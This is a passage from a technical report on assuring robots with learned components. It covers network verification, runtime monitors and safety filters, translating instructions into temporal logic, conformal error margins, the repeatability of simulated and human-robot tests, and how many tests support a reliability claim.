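The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. In the benchmark with the moving camera, the camera typically shifts by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a working robot moves far more. Another benchmark, which is about as close as the competition comes to "detect the person", requires a simplified object detector to keep finding the same object when the image changes slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but each proof starts from an image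 in which the network has already found the object.

In one benchmark, a network draws a picture of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the distance to the car and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can then state a region in terms of distance, which they can't do with pixels, so they don't have to choose individual images. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems, eight by proof and 12 by counterexample. A proof covers only the pictures that the first network can draw, so its value depends on how closely those pictures resemble real camera images.

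Learned controllers are much easier to verify when their inputs are a few measurements instead of images. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled every problem for 12 small networks that certify a controller's safety, proving six requirements and refuting six. Each network had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and the checks covered every state within set limits.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once; α,β-CROWN did so once. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but that benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

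### A monitor built from a requirement

Nobody can yet verify a large network as a whole, so engineers often leave it unverified and add a small component that they can verify. The simplest is a runtime monitor.

*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes how to generate a monitor automatically. In its example, a drone in strong wind draws so much current that it may not reach its destination. If the current to a motor stays above a limit for 10 seconds while the wind is also above a limit, the current must fall back to its limit within 10 seconds.

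1. An engineer writes this requirement in FRET's structured English.
2. FRET translates it into temporal logic that refers only to the past, because a monitor can't use readings that have not arrived yet.
3. A tool called Ogma converts the formula into Copilot, a language for monitors. The Copilot compiler produces C code that always finishes within a predictable time.
4. Ogma wraps this code in a component for ROS2. The component receives the current and wind readings, checks the formula whenever a new reading arrives, and sends a message if the drone has broken the requirement.

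If both readings rise above their limits and stay there, the condition is met after 10 seconds, and the monitor reports the problem at the deadline, 20 seconds after the readings rose. That may be soon enough for a battery, but a monitor that protects someone's hand needs a much shorter deadline.

The monitor works the same way whether the drone follows written rules or a network, because it uses only the readings. Another program or a person has to respond to its messages, since the monitor doesn't correct anything itself. It sends a message only when the drone breaks the requirement, so silence can mean either that the drone is meeting the requirement or that the monitor has crashed. Engineers can distinguish the two by adding a regular signal that shows the monitor is running.

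A monitor can also miss a violation when its inputs are wrong. The dressing robot must stop when it loses track of the person, and a network would normally supply the variable *lost*. If the network follows a dressing gown on a chair instead of the person, *lost* stays false and the monitor reports nothing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring where engineers can't fully verify perception. It adds that choosing a monitor's threshold from test results does not make the threshold a formal guarantee.

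### Replacing an unsafe action

A safety filter goes further than a monitor by checking each movement the network proposes and changing it if it is unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe. These filters permit only movements that keep *h* from falling too quickly, and choose the one closest to the proposed movement.

Suppose *h* is the distance between a gripper and a person, minus a minimum of 25 centimetres. The filter checks ten times a second and lets *h* shrink by at most a fifth each time. The gripper may therefore move up to 10 centimetres closer in one step when *h* is 50 centimetres, but only 2 centimetres closer when *h* is 10. If, at 10 centimetres, the network outputs a move of 5 centimetres closer and 5 to the side, the filter cuts the approach to 2 centimetres and leaves the sideways movement alone. As long as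 the person stands still, *h* can keep shrinking but never reaches zero.

This guarantee depends first on correct sensing. If the camera software places the person 30 centimetres too far away, the filter will let the gripper reach them. Engineers can sometimes avoid having to recognise people by keeping the robot away from everything, for example with a laser scanner that stops an arm when any object enters a zone. This doesn't work for a dressing robot, which has to touch one object in the room and avoid the others.

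A safe action must also always be available. If the person walks towards the gripper at 1.6 metres per second, or 16 centimetres per step, and the arm can retreat by only 10, *h* falls by at least 6 centimetres per step. Once *h* is below 30 centimetres, that is more than the fifth the filter allows, so no movement satisfies it. Engineers have to find such situations in advance and either make the robot react earlier or accept a weaker requirement. SARA shield uses a weaker requirement, ensuring only that the arm has stopped before anyone touches it.

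The filter also needs enough time to act. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision the monitor is supposed to prevent. If a large model takes half a second to interpret the scene, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres before it starts to brake.

Checking a movement before it starts avoids this delay, but the check may be out of date by the time the robot finishes moving. *Pre-VLA* (2026) screens a group of movements before the robot carries them out. If such a group lasted a second, someone could reach in after 0.2 seconds and the earlier check would miss them, so the robot would still need a fast check of distances during the movement.

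Some hazards are too hard to describe with a formula, so researchers train the filter as well. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this on a real arm handling a bag that could spill. Without a filter, the arm spilled the bag every time. A filter that took over completely near danger left the arm little freedom to move the bag. One that adjusted the movements more gradually removed the unsafe behaviour with less interference. But in one set of trials, the gradual filter sometimes pushed the robot into situations unlike those in its training, and the robot completed the task less often.

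*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes a filter that accepts a constraint in ordinary language. One trained network predicts whether a movement would break the constraint, and another takes control if it would. A carer could therefore add a rule without programming, but the filter meant to protect people is also unverified, because it is learned too.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence for such systems into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. They find that formal support is weak for long tasks that involve contact, such as dressing a person.

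### From an instruction to a formula

A language model can translate ordinary speech into temporal logic that a verified monitor or planner can use. *LabGuard* (2026) applies this idea by turning written laboratory rules into monitors for learned robot controllers. In simulated tests on tasks from the first four levels of the LabUtopia benchmark, the monitors intervened at a rate of at most 0.5% on every task and did not make the robots less successful.

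These results are good evidence that such monitors can run without disrupting the robot's work, but weak evidence that they enforce what the rules' writers meant. The figures do not measure how accurately the rules were translated, because a monitor built from a misunderstood rule might also intervene rarely. In most of the tests, the safety software itself counted the violations, and only a pouring experiment used an independent check.

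To measure accuracy, researchers need a set of instructions with formulas that people have already agreed on. They should compare formulas by meaning instead of spelling, since ¬F *spill* and G ¬*spill* both mean that the robot never spills anything.

A program can easily check that a formula is well formed, meaning that it follows the grammar of the logic. Whether it means what the speaker meant is a separate question. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "Don't hand me the knife until I've got my glove on." A language model might produce either of these:

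- (¬*give*) U *glove*
- G (¬*glove* → ¬*give*)

Both requirements are well formed, but only the first lets the robot hand over the knife after the person has put the glove on and taken it off again. The first also requires the person to put the glove on eventually, so if they decide not to cook, the robot has broken the requirement without doing anything wrong.

People often misjudge formal constraints, as Siu and colleagues found, so asking the speaker to approve a formula would be a poor safeguard. The robot can instead ask about a concrete case. A satisfiability checker can search for a run that one formula allows and the other forbids, so that the speaker's answer rules out one of them. The software can describe that run in ordinary words: "If you put your glove on and then take it off, may I still hand you the knife?"

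This works only if the correct formula is among the candidates. If the speaker meant that both hands must be gloved, neither formula is right, and the question would not reveal the error. The robot could also describe a few runs that the chosen formula allows, so the speaker can object.

### Error rates from calibration data

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* mentions work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that attaches guarantees to translations, but does not explain how. Conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues used to predict a person's movements, is one way to provide a statistical guarantee. It uses only a network's errors on a set of test cases, without examining its internal workings, so it works for a network of any size.

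Suppose a robot estimates the position of a person's hand, and its engineers measure the error in nine trials. From smallest to largest, the errors are 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 2.8, 3.5, 4.6 and 7.2 centimetres. The engineers want a margin that will cover the error in the next trial at least 80% of the time.

If the next trial comes from the same source as the first nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the first eight places, and so of being no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine measured errors, which sets the margin at 4.6 centimetres.

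With *n* measured errors and a target of 1 − *a*, the engineers multiply *n* + 1 by 1 − *a*, round up, and take the error in that position, counting up from the smallest. With nine trials and a 90% target, they would take the ninth error, 7.2 centimetres. For 95% they would need a tenth error, so nine trials are too few.

The 80% is an average over all trials. If one user in five has a tremor, the margin could fail every time for those users and never for anyone else, and the guarantee would still hold. The rate also applies to each estimate. If a robot makes ten estimates a second with a 90% margin, the margin will fail about once a second on average, so robots that work close to people need a much higher target.

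Engineers can apply the same method to translated instructions. They collect instructions whose correct formulas they know and record the score the language model gives each correct formula. They use these scores to calculate a cut-off that the correct formula will pass in, say, 90% of new cases. The robot keeps every candidate above the cut-off. It acts on the formula if only one is left and asks the speaker if there are several. Ladner and colleagues describe a verification tool that uses conformal prediction for large networks, and note that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

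All of this depends on new cases being like the old ones. They would not be if, for example, the engineers measured the nine errors in daylight and every error doubled in the evening.

| | Errors (cm) | Within 4.6 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 2.8, 3.5, 4.6, 7.2 | 8 of 9 |
| Evening | 1.6, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8, 4.8, 5.6, 7.0, 9.2, 14.4 | 4 of 9 |

The margin now fails more than half the time, and the calculation doesn't show this. With the evening errors, the engineers would get a margin of 9.2 centimetres. They have to keep measuring the hand's actual position after the robot is in use, for example with a second set of cameras, to discover that they need this margin.

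Changing the robot can invalidate the error measurements, just as a change in the light can. If its developers retrain the network, the old measurements describe a different program, and the engineers have to repeat them. Adding a safety filter can also make the measurements invalid, because the robot then moves differently and its camera records the person from new positions.

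## Can a test with people and robots be repeated?

The margin of 4.6 centimetres for a hand's position came from nine measurements. It is useful only if the engineers would get similar errors by measuring again, and many robot tests give different results when repeated. The same simulated drive can end in a crash one time and not the next. Tests that include a person are even harder to repeat, because the person remembers the first test.

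### Repeatable, reproducible, deterministic and accurate

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same team runs the same test under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when the team, site or set-up changes. A simulation is *deterministic* if the same starting state and actions always produce exactly the same run. Engineers often don't need determinism if they set a *tolerance*, the largest variation they will accept. *Accuracy* is how close the average result is to the true value.

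A test can be repeatable and still inaccurate. Suppose a simulated arm stops in 0.40 seconds in each of a thousand runs, and other laboratories get the same figure on their own computers. An engineer then times the real arm carrying a heavy part and gets 0.52, 0.57, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.53 seconds. These times vary, but their average of 0.55 seconds is much closer to the arm's true stopping time. More runs of the simulation would not reveal the error because they would give 0.40 seconds again.

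Running the same test on a second simulator might reveal an error in the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the same driving scenario can give different results on different simulators, and proposes searching for failures that occur on more than one. When results differ, at least one simulator is inaccurate, but simulators that agree may still share a mistake, such as modeling brakes that never overheat.

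### The same simulated junction, a thousand times

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested its repeatability in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, when few researchers had examined the question. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction, repeated each scenario 1,000 times, and recorded the position of each car and pedestrian every tenth of a second.

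They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre, because 1 metre would have been too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, and a trillionth of a metre would have flagged harmless rounding errors. They calculated the standard deviation of each car's or pedestrian's position across the runs at each moment, and reported the largest value.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Load of 75% or less, nothing after a collision counted |
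|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Less than a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Less than a billionth of a cm | Less than a billionth of a cm |

Every scenario with a car exceeded the tolerance. The researchers could stay within it only by keeping processor load at or below about 75% and ending each run at the first collision. Collisions also affected cars that weren't involved. About five seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, the other car's position began to vary widely between runs.

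The simulated pedestrian also shows that behaviour can be repeatable but unrealistic. In every run, CARLA deletes a pedestrian once a car has hit them, so an engineer could not learn what happens to a real person after the impact, however many times the test was repeated.

### Why identical runs diverge

A game engine runs in a loop, reading the inputs, calculating how everything moves, and drawing the picture. Chance and colleagues describe several ways this loop can produce different results from the same starting state.

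- **Variable time steps.** To keep a game smooth, the engine may set the length of each step by how long the last picture took to draw. A car at 10 metres per second moves 50 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds and a full metre in a step of 0.1 seconds, so a slow computer may detect a collision later.
- **Scheduling.** The operating system decides which task runs next. If another program needs the processor, the simulator's tasks may run late or in a different order.
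- **Parallel execution.** Several processor cores work at once, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run.

Order matters because computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.1, gives 0.6. The same order always gives the same error, but a different order can introduce a tiny difference into the run, which a collision can magnify.

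Variable time steps can't explain the 59 centimetres, because the team had fixed the step at 0.05 seconds. They suspected scheduling and tested this by giving the simulator priority over other programs. At 75% load, this reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it. Tying the simulator to a single core brought only about a 2% improvement.

These figures apply to one computer and one version of CARLA, so Chance and colleagues also give a procedure for measuring the variation on any system:

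1. Choose the cars and people to simulate, give them fixed routes with and without collisions, and set a tolerance. Change one suspected cause of variation at a time.
2. Fix the simulator's time step, its version and its random seeds, which are the numbers that start its random-number generators.
3. Check the computer's memory for faults, then vary the load on its processors and the priority of the simulator.
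4. Repeat each test, increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time, until the largest deviation seems certain to stay within the tolerance. Record positions, processor load and timing.
5. Judge the result by the largest deviation, not the average.

The fourth step matters because failures can be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three strayed by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a batch of 100 runs has about a 74% chance of including no stray runs.

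The measure used in the fifth step can hide such runs too. If three runs in 1,000 were 10 centimetres off at some moment and the rest were identical, the standard deviation would be only 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance. Engineers who want to catch a single bad run should also record the greatest distance between any run and the average.

### Tests that pass and fail at random

A difference of a few centimetres between runs may not matter if the car passes every time. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if its result changes when neither the test nor the program has changed. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short road scenarios ten times each in a later version of CARLA, with a neural network driving the car. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number of times the car broke at least one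 safety requirement differed between runs. "No collisions with other vehicles" was among the requirements most affected.

This definition is broad enough to count a scenario as flaky when it has one collision in some runs and two in others, even though the car fails every time. The share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may therefore be lower. Differences between runs can still matter. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes gets ahead before cutting in, and causes a severe crash that stops the test car. In other runs, it changes lane while still behind, and the test car recovers from a lighter collision and finishes the route.

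Osikowicz and colleagues also compared pairs of runs step by step. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that most of the differences begin when the simulator sets up the scene. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. But that experiment used a different driving program and had no pedestrians, so the low figure is of little use for testing a car around people.

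They advise checking for flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes a run, that takes at least 25 hours.

Some failures are worth recording even if they don't recur. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 658 simulated collisions involving Apollo, an open-source driving system, and ran each scenario nine more times. Only 471 of the collisions (72%) happened in every rerun. In one scenario, the car sometimes turned left from a straight-only lane and hit a vehicle waiting at the lights, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. An engineer who saw a run without a collision might dismiss the first crash as a glitch.

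Apollo's route planner is deterministic, but its inputs arrive at slightly different times in each run. Huai and colleagues therefore recorded the messages between Apollo's parts, worked out which ones the planner had used, and fed them to it again. For each of the 658 collisions, the planner produced the same faulty plan every time. This is a reliable way to study the planner's mistake and to check whether a new version still makes it. It can't show how the other driver would have responded to a better plan, because the recorded messages stay the same whatever the planner does.

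Robots controlled by learned models can add randomness of their own. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) tested GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model that produces each movement by refining random noise. With the same objects in the same places and the same instruction, it may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next. Delta debugging was used to cut failing tests down to the part that causes the failure. The shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because chance events had less time to alter the run.

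Unreported settings can affect a result as much as chance does. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) describes tests of OpenVLA on a standard set of simulated tasks. The model succeeded 68% of the time when the software restarted its random numbers for every attempt, and 78% when the software followed the original developers' sequence. The rate rose to 88% when the tests also used the developers' version of the simulator, which draws some surfaces differently. The published figure was 84.7%, and the papers concerned mention neither setting. A team that got 68% might wrongly conclude that the published result was false.

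### Resetting a physical scene

Simulation software can at least put every object back in exactly the same place, but in a laboratory a person usually has to do it. According to *RoboChallenge* (2025), the success rate of the same model on the same task with the same objects can vary from 0% to 100% between tests. In its experiment with three groups of testers, the results depended on how the testers chose and placed the objects. Testers could also distort a robot's score by adapting to it. For example, someone who notices that the robot does best with a cup near the middle of the table may start putting it there.

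Researchers now use several methods to restore a scene. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lay a reference picture over a live camera picture so that the tester can move each object until the two match. A photographer's light box around the scene keeps the lighting constant. The researchers also had to standardise the arm, because people assemble this model themselves and the motors' zero positions differ between arms. The same raw command would move two arms to different places, so the software converts commands into joint angles measured from a common pose.

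A robot can also reset its own scene. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a second program, trained on about 100 demonstrations, that undoes what the robot has just done. This saves days of human work and removes bias from the tester's habits, though the reset program may introduce its own bias.

Even when the tester resets the scene carefully, their expectations can bias the results. Someone who knows which robot program is new may give it a slightly easier start, or count a doubtful grasp as a success. To guard against this, the tester in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) saw only an anonymous label for each program, and the programs took turns in a rotating order on each layout. The tester restored each layout from photographs, and each program made three attempts at it. The researchers also gave the programs matching random noise, which removed one source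 of chance the tester could not control.

The final comparison covered 28 layouts and 420 attempts. Before scoring, the researchers excluded five other layouts that they couldn't restore reliably, so the results can't have influenced the choice. But this means the comparison doesn't cover scenes that are hard to restore, which make up most of a dressing robot's work because sleeves fall differently each time.

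*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports 1,800 physical trials, run blind and in random order, with 50 for each combination of task, program and test condition. In one task, turning a mug the right way up, the result depended on when the trials ended. The real robots succeeded more often than the simulated ones, but the simulation stopped at a fixed time, while a person decided when to end each physical trial. When the researchers applied the simulation's time limit to the physical trials, the success rate fell to about the same level as in simulation.

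Some variation builds up during the tests themselves. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports that a carton and some velcro wore out during the trials, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks. On one test bench, the front camera was misaligned for every program but one, so a comparison on that bench may partly reflect the camera's alignment.

Repeating trials of one trained network also can't show how the results would vary if its developers trained it again. The Toyota researchers point out that their figures leave out this variation, and so does *Mulligan* (2026), in which each program tested on the physical robot came from a single training run.

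### Comparing one laboratory with another

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, tested two robots, Spot and Stretch, in laboratories in two countries. The robots had to open doors and drawers in IKEA shelves by at least 10 centimetres. A program generated random arrangements of the shelves, each with a seed that anyone could use to rebuild it. Across 568 attempts, Spot did better than Stretch at both doors and drawers.

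The scores varied widely with the arrangements chosen. In three sets, Spot succeeded with 65%, 100% and 87.5% of drawers, and Stretch with 62%, 51% and 71%. A laboratory that used Spot's worst set and Stretch's best would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

Repeating attempts on the same arrangements doesn't solve this. If a robot attempts each task *J* times in each of *K* arrangements, the variance of its average score is

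(*σ*² + *B*/*J*) / *K*

where *σ*² is the variance between arrangements and *B* reflects chance within each one. More attempts shrink only *B*/*J*. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between arrangements and the team uses six, the average score keeps a standard deviation of at least 8 points, however often the robot tries. Testing both robots on the same arrangements removes much of the problem from a comparison, but developers who know the arrangements in advance may tune their robot to them.

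Each robot stayed in its own laboratory, so the results can't separate the effect of the site from that of the robot. The same researcher rebuilt the shared arrangements in both places, and Gläßer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much results would vary if independent teams rebuilt them.

Other evidence on differences between sites is encouraging but limited. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that three outside groups tested a learned grasping program with instructions from its developers, and their results broadly matched the developers' own. Huang and colleagues report consistent results from independently built copies of their set-up, which costs about $1,050 and was assembled by a newcomer within an hour. Both studies tested robots handling objects with no person in the way.

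*RoboArena* (2025) lets each tester choose a scene and a task instead of trying to match conditions between institutions. The tester compares two programs without knowing which is which, and software combines many such comparisons into a ranking. The ranking shows which programs tend to do better across varied conditions, but not whether any of them meets a requirement, such as letting go of a table leg within two seconds, because the better of two programs may still be too slow.

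### Repeating a test with people

People remember the first trial, so a tester can't reset them the way a cup can be put back in place. Someone who has already taken a table leg from the robot BERT 2 knows when its gripper will open, and reaches sooner the next time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that people may show less emotion as a robot's novelty wears off, and may give it less input as they come to trust it. Both changes affect what the robot's sensors receive, so the second test differs for the robot as well as for the person.

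Randomising the order of the tests deals with part of the problem. Suppose a first-time user needs 6 seconds to take a part from robot A and 5 seconds to take one from robot B, and practice with either robot makes the next handover 1.5 seconds faster.

| Order | Time with A (s) | Time with B (s) | Apparent advantage of B (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B first | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
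| Average of the two orders | 5.25 | 4.25 | 1.0 |

If everyone used A first, B would seem 2.5 seconds faster, and if everyone used B first, A would seem faster. Giving each order to a random half of the participants recovers the true difference of one second.

This works only if practice helps equally whichever robot people meet first. Suppose B startles people, so that they then approach A cautiously and take the full 6 seconds. The apparent advantage of B in the second row is then 1 second and the average rises to 1.75 seconds, so part of B's measured advantage comes from having frightened people.

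Using new participants for each robot prevents experience with one from affecting the test of the other. But because the two groups contain different people, the comparison needs more participants, and one group may by chance be younger or stronger. New participants also can't show how someone behaves after a thousand handovers. To repeat a test of long-term use, researchers have to give a new group the same months of experience.

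Scripting the person's behaviour does the most to make the robot's side of the test repeatable. A researcher playing the worker can say "ready", wait two seconds and pull, every time. Recorded movements, which Parma and colleagues used in their simulation, are more exact. A script is suited to testing the robot, such as whether it lets go when someone pulls. It can't be used to test the interaction, because neither an actor following a script nor a recording will hesitate or step back when the robot moves strangely. A script also leaves out any behaviour its writer didn't think of.

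Repeatable results with people are therefore usually about groups. *A Three-Site Reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO Robot* (Strait et al., 2020) tested one such result. In the joint Simon effect, a person who shares a simple reaction task with a partner responds more slowly when their own signal appears on the partner's side. The researchers built software that made a small humanoid robot behave the same way in three laboratories, located in Germany, in the American Midwest and near the border between the United States and Mexico. They observed the effect at all three.

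This is good evidence that a result about people and robots can carry over to other places and populations when the robot's behaviour is standardised. But pressing a button next to a robot is far simpler than putting an arm into a sleeve that the robot is holding. Participants in a dressing test affect what the robot does next, so the same software would not produce the same behaviour at each site.

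### Instruments in place of a body

For some questions, engineers can replace the person with an instrument. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, sets out methods for measuring the force and pressure when a robot touches someone. The instrument's spring and soft covering imitate the stiffness of a body part, and its sensors record the contact. Technicians place it where the robot could hit or trap a person, run the robot's normal movement, and compare the readings with the limits for that body part.

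Suppose the instrument's spring needs 75 newtons for each millimetre of compression. If the robot compresses it by 2 millimetres, the force is 150 newtons. The next impact at the same speed and angle should give nearly the same reading, because the spring doesn't change its behaviour as a person might by flinching, tiring or learning to keep clear. Another laboratory can use the same kind of instrument and check it against known weights. The robot's speed, its load and the instrument's mounting still have to match. A loosely fixed instrument, for example, gives way and records a lower peak force.

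Such a test measures only contact. It can show that a robot's arm presses on a shoulder with less than a stated force, but not whether the person expected the touch, found it painful or wanted the robot to stop. The spring also represents a body part in general, so repeatable readings may still be a poor guide to what a user with a frail shoulder can safely bear.

### What another team needs in order to rerun the test

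Many of the failures to repeat a result come from details that nobody wrote down. A test record should contain at least the following:

- **Software.** The exact versions of the robot's program, its trained network and any simulator, with every setting and random seed, including when the random numbers restart.
- **Computer.** The hardware, the load on its processors and the length of the simulator's time step.
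- **Robot and room.** The robot's calibration, speed and load, the positions of the cameras, the lighting, and the condition of objects that wear out.
- **Starting states.** The position of every object in every trial, as coordinates or photographs, and the method for restoring it.
- **People.** How the researchers recruited the participants, the participants' experience with robots, the exact instructions, any practice, and the order in which each person took the tests. If someone followed a script, the record should include it.
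- **Testers.** Who reset the scene and who scored the result, and whether they knew which program was running.
- **Rules.** The requirement under test, the definition of success, the time limit, and who could stop a trial and why.
- **Results.** The outcome of every trial, including those the researchers excluded and their reasons.

*Mulligan* is a good model for tests without participants. It provides a video of every trial behind its main comparisons, the individual outcomes, and the list of starting states, so readers can check whether the scenes matched. *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of robot tests with a public ranking, also publishes its videos and scores, and lets entrants appeal scores they think are wrong. Videos of a person getting dressed raise privacy problems, so researchers may have to publish measured movements instead, or let another team view the recordings under supervision.

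Before anyone reruns the test, the record should also state how close the second result must be to the first to count as a repeat. For a simulated car, this may be a distance, such as the 1 centimetre that Chance and colleagues chose. For a group of participants, it has to be a range for the average result, because no one in the new group will behave exactly like anyone in the old one.

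## How much do test results show, and what if they disagree with the proof?

How closely two teams' results should match depends largely on how many tests each team ran. A robot that completes nine out of ten handovers may have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a robot completes 100 handovers without failing. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher failure rate would make it smaller. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%. The 95% means that limits calculated this way are too low at most one time in 20. After *n* independent tests with no failures, the limit is close to 3/*n*.

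Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. One of BERT 2's handovers lasts just under a minute, so 30,000 of them would take about 58 eight-hour days without a break. A single failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. Simulating the same number of handovers would take 24 days on the laptop that Webster and colleagues used, though several computers could share the work.

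Most robots that handle objects sometimes fail, so engineers usually want a range for the success rate. A common textbook formula is unreliable when nearly every test succeeds. After 20 successes in 20 tests, it gives a range from 100% to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this by excluding only the success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. For the same 20 successes, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2%. According to *RoboLab* (2026), when the success rate is near 90%, the margin is about 19 percentage points either way after ten tests and about 6 after 100.

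Simulation makes much narrower margins affordable. Hoeffding's bound, a formula that holds whatever the true rate is, gives the number of runs as

*n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / 2*e*²

where *e* is the margin and *d* is the accepted chance that the true rate lies outside it. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, *n* is 18,445. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against this bound because it demands more runs than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson method needs at most 9,701 for the same margin and confidence. At the speed of BERT 2's simulator, that is about 8 days instead of 15. Halving the margin roughly quadruples either number.

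Comparing two robots takes more tests than people tend to expect. *Physical AI* calculates that engineers need about 356 independent tests of each robot to reliably tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example in which two control programs had 20 tests each. One scored 18 points higher, but there was still more than a one in ten chance that it was the worse program.

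Testers also have to decide beforehand when to stop. If they recalculate the range after every test and stop as soon as it looks narrow enough, the range will miss the true rate more often than they claim, as Budde and colleagues point out. Statisticians have designed other tests that allow early stopping. *Physical AI* describes one that reduces the number of trials by up to 32%.

### Do the tests resemble actual use?

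All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and happen under the same mix of conditions as actual use. The nuclear industry has relied on such tests for its emergency shutdown systems. At the Sizewell B power station in England, engineers put the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain why the assumptions are reasonable there. The system restarts from the same state after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. A failure is also easy to recognise, because the reactor should shut down every time.

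A handover test is harder to repeat because the person remembers the last attempt, and harder to score because someone has to judge whether the person was ready for the object.

A good test result can be almost worthless if the mix of conditions in the tests doesn't match the mix in use. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of situation, which puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Only six of those tests cover the rarest situation. Suppose the system is a handover robot and the rarest situation is a worker wearing thick gloves. Passing six tests can't rule out a failure rate as high as 39% with gloves. That hardly matters while gloves make up 0.2% of handovers. But if the factory turns down its heating and the share rises to 10.2%, the limit for all handovers becomes 39% of 10.2%, or about 40 failures in 1,000.

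Another 300 clean tests with gloves would bring the limit back to 1 in 1,000. If the engineers don't know which kind of situation might become more common, they can run 300 extra tests of each kind. This adds 50% to the total number of tests, and the limit then holds even if any one kind becomes 10 percentage points more common.

The number of tests can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. If ten people each take a part from a robot 100 times, the team has 1,000 results but has observed only ten people. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, which should be judged by the number of objects tried. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated test of factory robots, recommends counting a whole run as one observation when each job starts from the state the previous job left.

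*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can derive a cautious limit from failure-free tests that may not be independent, by including that doubt in the calculation.

### What an update does to old evidence

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it, and so do a network's measured errors. In the nuclear industry, engineers who correct an error in a shutdown system have to restart its reliability tests from zero.

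That seems wasteful if the new version is almost certainly better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much the old evidence is still worth. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The middle column below gives the highest average failure rate that fits these beliefs. In the last column, the assessor is also 50% sure that the old version has no faults.

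| Clean tests of the new version | Highest expected failure rate | The same, if the old version may be faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

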